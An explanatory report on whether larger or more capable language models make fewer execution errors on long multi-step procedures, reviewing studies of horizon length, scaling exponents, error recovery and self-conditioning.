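# Do more capable language models make fewer errors when executing multi-step algorithms?

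## What is an execution error, and how do small error rates add up?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes how likely each possible next token is, based on its context. The context is all the text so far, including the user's request and the model's own output. Software then picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Researchers call such models autoregressive.

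A model usually does better on a hard question if it writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Since about September 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train models to write a long chain of thought by default. These models are called thinking models or reasoning models.

Much of the work people give language models consists of many small steps in a fixed order, such as adding up a column of figures or updating a few hundred records by the same rule. An execution error occurs when a model gets one of these steps wrong even though it has the full procedure and every fact it needs. A model that averages one error per thousand steps will usually complete a ten-step task correctly, but it is very unlikely to complete a five-thousand-step task without an error.

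### Knowledge, planning and execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that separates execution from the other things a model has to get right. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user supplies one or more words from the dictionary, and the model has to look up each word's number and add it to a running total that starts at zero. One lookup and one addition make up a step.

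Three entries in their prompt are *alone* (46), *doubt* (−64) and *adult* (84). If the words arrive in that order, the correct running totals are 46, −18 and 66. A model without the dictionary would fail for lack of knowledge, because the number for *doubt* appears nowhere else. A model that had to choose the words itself to reach a user's goal might fail at planning, which means deciding which steps to take and in what order. A model given the dictionary and the list of words has both the knowledge and the plan, but it might still carry out a step incorrectly, for example by writing −8 instead of −18.

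Because Sinha and colleagues give the model both the dictionary and the words, they can attribute nearly every mistake to execution. The main exception is formatting. They mark an answer wrong if the model omits the required tags or puts anything other than a single number inside them. This happened roughly one time in ten, and more often with one mid-sized model that repeatedly did its sums inside the tags.

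Sinha and colleagues argue that many failures partway through a long puzzle are slips in carrying out a plan the model already had, though an observer may conclude that the model cannot reason. They acknowledge that planning and execution errors are harder to separate in real work than in a running sum, because there may be several correct plans, and the number of actions and the difficulty of each depend on the plan the model picks.

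### Step accuracy, task accuracy and horizon length

Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy as the share of runs in which the model makes a given update correctly, whether or not the total it started from was right. Suppose the model above writes 46, −8 and 76. The last total is wrong, but the third step counts as correct because −8 + 84 = 76. Only the second step counts as an error. The per-step error rate is one minus step accuracy.

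Task accuracy is a stricter measure. It is the share of runs with no error at any step up to a given point, so the run just described counts as a failure from its second step onward, regardless of later steps.

Horizon length is the number of steps a model can execute without error at a given success rate, 50% by default. Sinha and colleagues measure it as the first step at which task accuracy drops below that rate. A horizon length of 69 steps therefore means that by about step 69, half of the runs contain at least one mistake.

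### Three meanings of "more capable"

Whether more capable models make fewer execution errors depends on what has changed between the models. The evidence mixes three comparisons.

One measure of a model's capability is its size, which is the number of parameters it has. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. Developers often release families of models that differ mainly in size. Sinha and colleagues tested the Qwen3 family at 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 family at 4, 12 and 27 billion. Models within a family are similar in most other ways, so comparing them is the cleanest test of whether size itself reduces errors.

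The amount of reasoning before an answer can vary even when the model stays the same. OpenAI lets developers set how much a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra reasons, with settings that depend on the model and can range from "none" to "max". Two results for one model name may therefore reflect quite different behaviour. For the same reason, Sinha and colleagues separated model size from reasoning. They compared sizes using models that had to answer at once, then checked whether the pattern held when the models could reason first.

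Most readers have in mind a comparison between an older generation of models and a newer one, but several things change between generations. A newer model isn't necessarily larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI probably used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI attributes the gain to post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on large amounts of text. It estimates that new reasoning techniques allowed roughly a tenfold cut in that initial computation for the same performance, though the exact figures are uncertain. For a more recent generation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. If such a model carries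 out a longer procedure than its predecessor did, users benefit, but the result alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Let *p* be the step accuracy, and suppose that it is the same at every step and does not depend on what happened earlier. The chance of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting *t* steps right is

*p*^*t*.

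To find the horizon length *H* at a success rate *s*, set *p*^*H* equal to *s* and take natural logarithms of both sides. This gives *H* ln *p* = ln *s*, and so

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

Sinha and colleagues state this result as their Proposition 1, rounding *H* up to a whole step. With a step accuracy of 0.99 and a success rate of 50%, the calculation is −0.6931 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Other values follow in the same way:

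| Step accuracy | Horizon length at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 2 steps | less than 1 step |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

When *p* is close to one, ln *p* is almost exactly minus the per-step error rate, so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by that rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long, however low the rate was to begin with.

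A gain of the same number of percentage points in step accuracy adds more steps to the 50% horizon when accuracy is already high. Raising accuracy from 50% to 80% lengthens the horizon only from one step to about three. Raising it from 99.0% to 99.1% lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 77, and raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% lengthens it from 346 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues differentiate the formula and find that, near perfect accuracy, each small gain in *p* adds steps in proportion to ln 2 / (1 − *p*)².

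Running the calculation backwards gives the step accuracy a model needs for its horizon to keep doubling. A horizon of one step requires a step accuracy of 0.5, two steps require 0.707, four require 0.841, eight require 0.917 and sixteen require 0.958. Each doubling requires a smaller improvement than the one before, so a chart of single-step scores would flatten out even as the length of feasible tasks grew exponentially. Sinha and colleagues call this the illusion of diminishing returns, and they conclude that short benchmarks can understate the value of further investment in larger models and more computation.

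The arithmetic supports the main point, provided that its assumptions hold. It also shows that the relevant differences are hard to measure on short tests. On a thousand one-step questions, a model with a step accuracy of 0.999 would make one mistake on average, and a model with 0.9999 would most likely make none. By the formula, the second model has ten times the horizon of the first, but few people would infer that from a difference of one mistake. Distinguishing the two models requires long runs or a very large number of short ones.

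The required success rate matters just as much. Raising it from 50% to 99% replaces ln 0.5 with ln 0.99 in the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the horizon shrinks by a factor of about 69 at any step accuracy. A model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only about 10 steps 99% of the time. To complete 693 steps at the 99% rate, it would need to make about one error in 69,000 steps instead of one in 1,000. Raising the requirement from 50% to 80% shortens the horizon by a factor of about three. Headline figures for long tasks often use the 50% rate, which is sensible for measuring a model but too low for work such as running a payroll.

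### LeCun's version of the formula

The same formula was used earlier to argue against language models. Yann LeCun, who worked at New York University and Meta, made this argument in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at the University of Washington. He let *e* stand for the probability that any one token takes the output outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as the answer grows. He wrote on his slide that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and argued that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He had made the argument before, in slides from March 2023 that Sinha and colleagues cite. In a version from a New York University seminar, quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, he included the condition "assuming independence of errors" with the formula.

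Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens when the per-token error rate *e* is 1%, and about every 700 when it is 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues use the same mathematics but reach a hopeful conclusion because they ask a different question. A long enough output will almost certainly contain a mistake at any fixed error rate, however small, but a low enough error rate will make mistakes rare in an output of any given length. The two sides disagree about how low the error rate can go, which the algebra doesn't settle.

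LeCun counts tokens, whereas a model may write one short number or several hundred tokens of working for each step of the running sum. In the running-sum experiments, models that reasoned first could carry out far more steps than models that answered at once. On a strict per-token reading, they should have done worse, because a long chain of thought has more chances to go wrong.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues, in reply to LeCun, that some tokens are riskier than others. It cites a measurement in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. It proposes one error rate, *e*<sub>key</sub>, for these key tokens and a much lower rate, *e*<sub>non</sub>, for the rest. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, the probability of a correct output becomes (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)^*k* × (1 − *e*<sub>non</sub>)^(*n* − *k*).

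At a uniform 1% error rate, a text of 1,000 tokens has about one chance in 23,000 of being fully correct. If only 90 of those tokens carry the 1% risk and the others carry none, the chance is 40%. If key tokens remained 9% of the text at every length, the decay would still be exponential, though about eleven times slower, and at 10,000 tokens the chance would be down to about one in 8,500. Avoiding exponential decay requires *k*, the number of key tokens, to grow more slowly than the text or to stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and describe their work as a synthesis of other people's evidence, with no fitted curves of its own. The hypothesis may be plausible for an essay, where a few decisions commit the author to most of what follows. In a running sum, however, every number affects the result, so the number of critical steps grows in proportion to the length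 of the task.

### Where the assumptions fail

Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration. It holds only if step accuracy is constant, with each step independent of the others, and the model never recovers from a mistake. Measurements contradict both conditions.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested constancy and independence together in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. They gave Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash three tasks that repeat one operation many times, with calculators and code switched off. The tasks were replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, adding two long whole numbers, and multiplying strings of Pauli operators, which are symbols from quantum mechanics that follow a small multiplication table. For most task lengths, they posed 100 problems,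 and they counted an answer as correct only if it was entirely correct.

If the success rate were *p*^*t*, its logarithm would fall in a straight line as the strings got longer. It fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task. Success stayed nearly perfect at short lengths, then collapsed around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 positions, depending on the model and task. Several curves fitted this collapse about equally well, so the data rule out *p*^*t* but don't establish which formula should replace it.

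Under *p*^*t*, splitting a task in half should not help, because *p*^(*t*/2) multiplied by itself is *p*^*t*. But in another experiment, Hou and colleagues split the Pauli task into two separate requests and had the model combine the results. The length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded half the time rose from about 80 positions to 136, and to 155 with three parts. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost many correct partial results when combining them. The experiment doesn't show whether errors become more common towards the end of a long answer or whether a long task raises the risk at every position. Sinha and colleagues, who tracked their models turn by turn, found that accuracy fell as a run went on.

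Success rates averaged over many models can instead fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 models, from 1.5 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion, written arithmetic procedures and two starting numbers. The models' first answers were right 63% of the time on 5-step procedures and 20% of the time on 95-step ones. Under the formula, the 63% implies a step accuracy of about 0.912 and a success rate of only 0.015% at 95 steps, while the 20% implies a step accuracy of 0.983. The implied accuracy is higher for the longer procedures because the average pools strong models with weak ones, and the strong ones account for most of the successes once the weak ones have failed. It does not show that models get more careful as procedures grow. Some of the failures were also missing or premature answers, which the formula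 does not describe, and for both reasons a step accuracy calculated from a pooled success rate is of little use.

The assumption that models never recover holds better in some settings than in others. Miranda suggests replacing it with a process that has two states, on course and off course, and a nonzero chance of getting back. If a model goes off course with probability *e* at each step and returns with probability *r*, then in the long run it is on course a fraction *r* / (*r* + *e*) of the time. With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that fraction is 91%, however long the task becomes. Such recovery cannot raise task accuracy, which counts a run as failed after any error, but it can raise the share of jobs that end with the right result, which for many jobs is what the user cares about.

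Panda and colleagues found that models almost never corrected a wrong first answer later in the same output. Models sometimes gave more than one answer, but counting any correct answer instead of only the first raised average accuracy by 0.03 percentage points. This measure cannot detect errors that a model corrects in its chain of thought before it answers.

Agents, meaning models that act through software tools and get a response after each action, recover far more often. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks and identified 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help. They corrected 55% of errors on desktop tasks (659 of 1,202) and 33% on web tasks (66 of 201), but the two sets of tasks involved different models and different records. In a typical case, an agent typed an airport code into the browser's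 address bar, detected a problem and went back to the airline's page. The paper also counts misread instructions and unproductive loops as errors, so its figure covers more than execution.

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, report much lower numbers. They had 12 models take over simulated customer-service and personal-app tasks just after an agent had made a mistake. The best model recovered completely in 16% of its runs without assistance and in 27% with guidance on how to repair the damage. This standard is demanding, since the model has to undo the error, leave other records intact, finish the task and, where there is a user, tell them what went wrong. In most runs, a different model had made the mistake. At least 15 of the 129 starting points had no possible fix, and runs from these still counted as failures.

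The kind of error probably explains part of the gap between 52% and 16%. Text in the wrong box is visible on the next screen, but other errors are harder to notice. In one case that Dokme and colleagues describe, an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and the system reports success. A wrong running total is also hard to notice, because −8 looks as plausible as −18. Unless the model redoes the addition, every later total carries the mistake.

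## Do larger models make fewer execution errors than smaller ones of the same family?

In controlled tests that give the model the procedure, larger models usually complete more steps before their first mistake than smaller models of the same family. Estimates of the gain differ widely. A fit to four language models implies that a model with ten times as many parameters completes about 1.4 times as many steps, while a fit to much smaller, purpose-built models implies about 2.3 times as many.

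### The running sum at seven model sizes

The most direct comparison of model sizes uses the running-sum task. Sinha and colleagues prepared 100 runs from a fixed list of 100 words. For each run, they gave the words new random values and drew a sequence of words, with repeats allowed. Every model received the same runs, one word per turn, and had to answer immediately.

Every model was nearly perfect on the first step except the two smallest, the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The other five could manage a single lookup and addition, but their task accuracy still fell quickly. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Under the constant-accuracy formula, a 15-step horizon corresponds to a step accuracy of 0.955, so the model averaged at least one error every 22 steps or so over those turns.

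Within each family, horizon length increased with model size. Larger models were also more accurate at individual turns, and the gap widened as the runs went on. A one-step test would not have revealed most of this difference, because models with 8 billion or more parameters scored nearly the same on it.

Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size, because they had at most four sizes from any one family. They say only that the improvements do not seem to be diminishing. Their caution is reasonable because the largest Qwen3 model they compared is only eight times the size of the smallest. Several differently shaped curves would pass close to three or four points over such a narrow range, and their predictions for a model ten times larger could differ greatly.

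The size trend held when Sinha and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. It also held when they let the models reason first. Every model failed without reasoning as soon as a turn contained two words instead of one, but all of them could handle two words with reasoning. When the models reasoned about ten words per turn, the horizon again increased with model size.

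Some of the measured gap comes from formatting rather than arithmetic, because smaller models lost more marks for breaking the answer format. At ten words per turn, Gemma 3 12B filled its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in, and after that none of its answers had the right format. These problems probably exaggerate the effect of size somewhat, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, since formatting failures made up a small share of answers in most runs with one word per turn.

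### Why size helps when the model already knows enough

The running sum doesn't require storing more facts or finding better plans, the two abilities often used to explain the advantage of larger models. To find out what goes wrong, Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at adding two supplied numbers and at looking up a word's number when they had no total to maintain. When the user supplied each number and the model only had to add it to its running total, accuracy was higher than on the full task but still declined slowly. The difficulty seems to come from keeping a total up to date while also looking things up.

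Larger models may execute steps more reliably because they contain redundant circuits, several internal pathways that compute the same result, so an error in one matters less. Sinha and colleagues proposed this as a possible explanation but tested it only indirectly, by taking a majority vote over many answers from a smaller model. Voting did not match the gain from using a larger model. This is weak evidence against the idea, because repeated answers from one model can share the same mistake, while pathways inside a larger model might fail independently. Nobody has yet shown which internal difference lets larger models execute longer tasks.

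### A horizon that grows slowly with size

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured the growth and found it slow. In their main task, a model must rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. The model writes out each swap and the resulting list. A program then applies the swaps to the starting list and checks whether they produce the target, so a solution with more swaps than necessary still counts as correct.

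The "Deterministic Horizon", written *d*\*, is the depth at which a model's accuracy without tools crosses 50%. Qwen 2.5 had a *d*\* of 19 at 7 billion parameters and 28 at 72 billion. Llama 3.1 had a *d*\* of 20 at 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 had 28 at 70 billion, but these two models differ in version as well as size.

Guo and colleagues fit these four values with

*d*\* ≈ 0.314 × √*d*<sub>model</sub>,

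where *d*<sub>model</sub> is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. The smaller Llama has a width of 4,096. The square root is 64, and the formula gives 20.1. The larger one has twice the width, which multiplies the result by √2 and gives 28.4.

They also report that a formula based on the number of parameters, *N*, fits at least as well:

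*d*\* ∝ *N*^0.16.

If the horizon grows as the parameter count to the power 0.16, a model with ten times the parameters has a horizon about 1.4 times as long (10^0.16), or about 29 steps instead of 20. Doubling the horizon would take about 76 times the parameters (2^(1/0.16)).

The two formulas agree because width and parameter count usually grow together. The number of parameters in such a network is roughly proportional to its number of layers times the square of its width. If a developer increases layers and width in proportion, *N* grows as the cube of the width, so the square root of the width grows as *N*^(1/6), an exponent of 0.167. Distinguishing the two formulas would require models of equal size but different widths. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and present the width formula as an empirical trend that their theory does not imply.

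The exponent is also uncertain. The four models are effectively two sizes measured twice, and repeated runs varied by 1.2 to 1.5 steps (one standard deviation). Moving the two Llama horizons by one standard deviation in opposite directions changes the exponent from about 0.10 to 0.21, so tenfold growth could multiply the number of steps by anything from 1.3 to 1.6. The width formula matches the four values to within 1.5%, which is closer than the measurements justify. This match doesn't test the formula's ability to predict, because Guo and colleagues chose the constant 0.314 by inspecting those same values.

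GPT-4o solved 28% of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps and had a *d*\* of 22, while Llama-3.3-70B solved only 25% of them but had a *d*\* of 28. These results are hard to reconcile. For both Llama figures to be right, its accuracy would have to stay at 50% or more up to 28 swaps and then average no more than about 11% on deeper puzzles, assuming that puzzles were spread evenly over depths 21 to 30. GPT-4o's accuracy declined much more gradually. The *d*\* values may therefore be less exact than the run-to-run variation suggests. Within each family, the larger model still did better on both measures. Accuracy on the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps rose from 18% to 25% for Llama and from 17% to 28% for Qwen 2.5.

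### Whether the two results conflict

Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing gains, while an exponent of 0.16 means that each extra step requires a larger increase in parameters than the last. Both findings could be true, because the *N*^0.16 curve looks nearly straight over a short range. An increase from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, for example, would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.39, such as from 10 steps to 14. Without an exponent for the running sum, nobody can say whether its horizon grows faster than the one for the puzzles.

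The two horizons are also measured differently. In the running sum, any wrong update ends the run, while a swapping puzzle counts as solved as long as the listed swaps reach the target. The running-sum models had to answer immediately at each turn, whereas the puzzle models wrote their working in one long reply. Deeper puzzles also tend to use longer lists, so the model has more items to copy at each swap. This makes a step at depth 40 harder than one at depth 5, which alone would slow the growth of *d*\*.

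The most obvious difference is that the puzzle model has to plan the swaps itself, though this takes fairly little planning. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target always brings the list one swap closer to it, so a model that follows this rule never needs to search.

Other tasks from the same paper suggest that planning doesn't explain the slow growth. In one, the model traces the values of variables through a short Python program, which fixes every step. The 50% horizon was 19 for the smaller Llama and 27 for the larger, a ratio of 1.42. In another, the model simulates a simple machine that moves between states according to fixed rules, and the horizons were 21 and 29, a ratio of 1.38. Both ratios are close to the 1.40 on the swapping puzzle. They should have been higher if the need to plan were holding back the larger model on that puzzle.

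Both papers are better read as finding a real benefit from size, though a modest one for models of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 generation when they worked through a whole problem in one reply. Guo and colleagues limited visible output to 8,192 tokens, which could have cut off some long attempts but probably made little difference. Of the 2,880 attempts they sampled for a study of failures, they had to exclude only 12 because of the limit or a connection timeout.

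### Following supplied rules

A second test of pure execution, this one without arithmetic, comes from *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025). Models were given a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with rules that determine the next state from the current state and an action. A typical rule is that the action *red* moves the machine from *cat* to *desk*. The words are arbitrary, so a model cannot guess the next state from their meaning. The prompt contains every rule, and the model only has to apply the right one and keep track of the current state.

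Step accuracy and task accuracy both rose with size across a range of Qwen models when the task had four states, five actions and one action per turn. Qwen3-235B did best by a wide margin, but its task accuracy was only about 50%. Samiei and colleagues conclude that scaling alone may not produce real competence at following procedures.

The size result supports the running-sum experiment, but the conclusion goes further than the data. A task accuracy of 50% shows only that the test was about as long as the model's horizon, the number of steps it can complete correctly half the time. If errors were independent, halving the per-step error rate would raise the score on the same test from 50% to 71%, and halving it again would raise it to 84%. A plateau across several larger models would be evidence of a limit, but Samiei and colleagues found a steady rise.

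Samiei and colleagues compared a machine with 2 states and 40 actions to one with 40 states and 2 actions, each with 80 rules. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a task accuracy of about 50% on the 2-state machine and 100% on the 40-state machine. Qwen3-235B also did much better with 40 states. This is their most surprising result, since a random guess at the next state would be right half the time on the 2-state machine. They suggest that a model struggles to pick one rule out of 40 that all begin with the same state, though they did not test this explanation directly.

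If per-step accuracy is constant, 50% accuracy after 50 steps implies an error rate of about 1.4% per step, yet the same model made no visible errors on the other machine. A model's horizon therefore depends on the task, and a scaling exponent from one task may not apply to another. Someone designing a procedure could gain more from rearranging its rules than from switching to a larger model.

In this test too, larger models still needed to write out intermediate steps. When Samiei and colleagues supplied two actions per turn, accuracy collapsed, just as it did with two words per turn in the running sum. Accuracy recovered substantially when the model could reason first, because it could write down the state after the first action before applying the second.

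The arithmetic procedures of Panda and colleagues are less useful for judging the effect of size, despite the wide range of models tested. Six models lost more than 55 percentage points of accuracy between 5-step and 95-step procedures. They include a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model and the 1.1-trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5. But the loss in percentage points is a poor measure of the effect of size, because it is limited by a model's accuracy on the short procedures. Two 7-billion-parameter models lost very little because they were almost always wrong even on those.

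Most of the 15 models also come from different developers, with different training, so comparing a small one with a large one reveals little about the effect of size. The closest thing to a family is three models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on the output of its larger R1 model. From the shortest procedures to the longest, the share of replies with a readable answer fell by 37 percentage points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 61 points for the one with 7 billion and 25 points for the one with 14 billion. The drop was largest for the middle model, so these models show no simple trend with size in how often they finish and report a result.

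Two other features of the test make it hard to interpret failures as slips at equally difficult steps. OpenAI's model often answered near the start of its reply without writing out the steps, so its score partly reflects its approach rather than its accuracy at each step. Some procedures also consist of repeated multiplication, with results that range over more than 190 orders of magnitude, and their later steps involve much longer numbers than earlier ones. Answers had to match the correct value to three decimal places. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

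### A power law for per-step error

The language models above differ in training as well as size, and most of the tests infer the error rate from whole runs. Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel is All You Need*, avoided both problems by training their own models, though these are far from ordinary language models because they take in and produce only images. A question appears as printed text on a small canvas, and the model draws a new version of the canvas with one more step of working. That image becomes the input for the next step. For an arithmetic expression with four operations, the model carries out one operation in each new image.

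Chu and colleagues trained models at five sizes, from 7.6 million to 458 million parameters, using the same training recipe and five random seeds per size. To measure per-step error, they gave the model a correct canvas at every step and checked whether the next image contained a wrong character, so the model's earlier mistakes could not affect the result. Each test set had 4,096 such steps.

On a mixture of arithmetic expressions, four-digit multiplication and factual questions, the median error fell from 17.4% at the smallest size to 6.4% at 130 million parameters. A power law, in which error is a constant times the number of parameters raised to a fixed power, fits the four smaller sizes well:

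error ≈ 49.6 × *N*^(−0.360).

Chu and colleagues fitted the formula without the largest model size, then used that size to test it. The formula predicted an error of 3.81% at 458 million parameters, and the measured median was 3.74%, which is 2% lower in relative terms. They repeated the fit and test on a visual task in which the model has to trace one of several crossing curves. The exponent for this task was −0.340, and the measured error of 13.6% was 8% above the predicted 12.6%.

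The held-out test is a strength that none of the language-model studies above shares, but it is less precise than the small discrepancies suggest. With five training runs per size, the 90% interval for the discrepancy runs from −26% to +23% on the text tasks and from −4% to +24% on curve tracing. The largest model is only 3.5 times the size of the next one down, so the extrapolation is short. A different curve that bent slightly at larger sizes could also have passed the test.

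If the power law holds, increasing the parameters tenfold divides the per-step error by 10^0.36, or about 2.3. Under the constant-accuracy formula, the horizon then grows by about the same factor, so doubling the horizon takes about seven times the parameters. Applied to the measured errors, the formula gives a horizon of under 4 steps for the smallest model and about 18 for the largest. These horizons are calculated because the problems were only a few steps long.

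Two features limit what the result implies for language models. Chu and colleagues trained their models on the tasks they tested, whereas a general language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else. The text average also includes factual questions, where an error may be a failure to recall a fact instead of a failure of execution. The curve-tracing result does not have this second problem, and its exponent is nearly the same.

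A separate experiment in the paper shows why small gains in per-step error can look like a sudden new ability. Models that drew each step solved 3.7% of three-step word problems at 7.6 million parameters, 47.8% at 33 million and 78.6% at 130 million. Models that had to produce the answer in a single image solved about 1% at every size. As with two words or two actions per turn, more parameters helped only once the model could record its intermediate results.

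### From training compute to horizon length

Developers who build larger models usually care about compute, the total amount of calculation used in training. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step argument linking compute to horizon length.

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. No model could remove all of it, but many experiments have found that the removable part, *L*, falls as a power of training compute, *C*. This gives *L* = *A* × *C*^(−α), where *A* and α are constants.

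Fogelson and colleagues treat the loss *L* as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces a correct token. If an answer needs *T* tokens and each is independent, the chance of getting them all right is *e*^(−*LT*). When *LT* is small, the chance of an error is close to *LT*, so the error rate is proportional to the loss and also falls as *C*^(−α).

Under the horizon formula, the number of steps a model can complete at a fixed success rate is inversely proportional to its error rate, so the horizon grows as *C*^α. If developers increase compute exponentially over time, the error rate falls exponentially and the horizon rises exponentially.

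Using the scaling measurements that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for the Chinchilla model, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15. Ten times the compute would multiply the horizon by about 1.4.

The estimates compare as follows. For the image models, the horizon figures assume that horizon is inversely proportional to error.

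| Basis of the estimate | What increases | Exponent for horizon | Gain in steps from a tenfold increase | Increase needed to double the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% depth on swapping puzzles, four language models | Parameters | 0.16 | 1.4 times | 76 times |
| Per-step error on text tasks, image models | Parameters | 0.36 | 2.3 times | 7 times |
| Per-step error on curve tracing, image models | Parameters | 0.34 | 2.2 times | 8 times |
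| Loss of language models, by argument | Training compute | 0.15 | 1.4 times | 90 times |

The similarity between the first and last rows is partly a coincidence, because parameters and compute are different quantities. Compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters only if the amount of training data stays the same. If a developer increases data and parameters by the same factor, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, ten times the parameters requires about a hundred times the compute. The horizon predicted from this argument would then be about twice as long, which is closer to the figures for the image models.

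Only the first step of the argument rests on extensive measurement. The second assumes that a model's execution errors shrink in proportion to its average loss on ordinary text. Most of that text contains no procedure, and many of its tokens have several reasonable continuations, so execution errors could shrink faster or slower than the loss. Chu and colleagues trained every model size for the same number of steps on the same amount of data, so compute was roughly proportional to parameter count. Their models' error fell with an exponent more than twice the one the argument predicts. Specialised training on tasks with one correct answer may explain the difference, but no one has measured execution errors against compute across a family of language models.

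Fogelson and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by Whitfill and colleagues of a power law between training compute and the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. This is closer to direct evidence for the conclusion, but Whitfill and colleagues estimated some of the task lengths from benchmark scores, and success on such tasks depends on planning and knowledge as well as execution.

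The argument does explain why observers can disagree about whether larger models are still worth the cost. Suppose one developer's model makes an error on 1% of steps and a richer developer's model on 0.1%, and these rates later fall to 0.1% and 0.001%. The difference in step accuracy shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1, but the ratio between the horizons grows from 10 to 100. Someone who checks every step will see the two models converge, while someone who wants to leave a model running for as long as possible will see the richer developer's lead grow.

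Both explanations assume a constant error rate within a run. Guo and colleagues fit GPT-4o's results on the swapping puzzles with an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step, which gives a horizon of about 22. Halving the starting rate alone would lengthen the horizon only to about 29, whereas it would double to 44 if it were inversely proportional to the error rate. If ten times the parameters cut the starting rate by a factor of 2.3, as in the image models, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.3, close to what Guo and colleagues found for language models. If errors rise this way, the slow growth of *d*\* is compatible with the faster fall in per-step error. The gain from a larger model would then depend heavily on whether size also slows the rise in errors during a run.

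## Why do errors become more frequent as a run goes on, and does scale stop it?

Every turn of the running-sum task requires the same lookup and addition, yet models become less accurate as a run goes on. Part of the decline comes from the growing context, a problem that larger models largely overcome. Another part comes from mistakes already in the context, which still make larger models less accurate when they answer immediately. Thinking before each answer removed this effect in the running sum, but thinking models still do worse on some other tasks when their context contains a wrong answer.

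### Longer context and earlier mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations for the decline. The first is that a longer context may make the relevant information harder to use, even if everything in the context is correct. The second, which they call self-conditioning, is that a model may make more mistakes because its context contains its own earlier ones. Language models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and after a series of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

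Self-conditioning means that after a wrong total, the model becomes more likely to get the next addition wrong. This is different from simply carrying the wrong total forward, which involves no new error.

In an ordinary run, the context gets longer and accumulates mistakes at the same time. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers are correct, any loss of accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. Because the length stays the same as the share of wrong answers rises, any further loss must come from the mistakes.

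Sinha and colleagues found that even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but this loss shrank as models got larger. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. All three became less accurate as the share of errors in the history increased. The paper describes this effect, called self-conditioning, as increasing with model size. However, a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily leave it less accurate than a smaller model.

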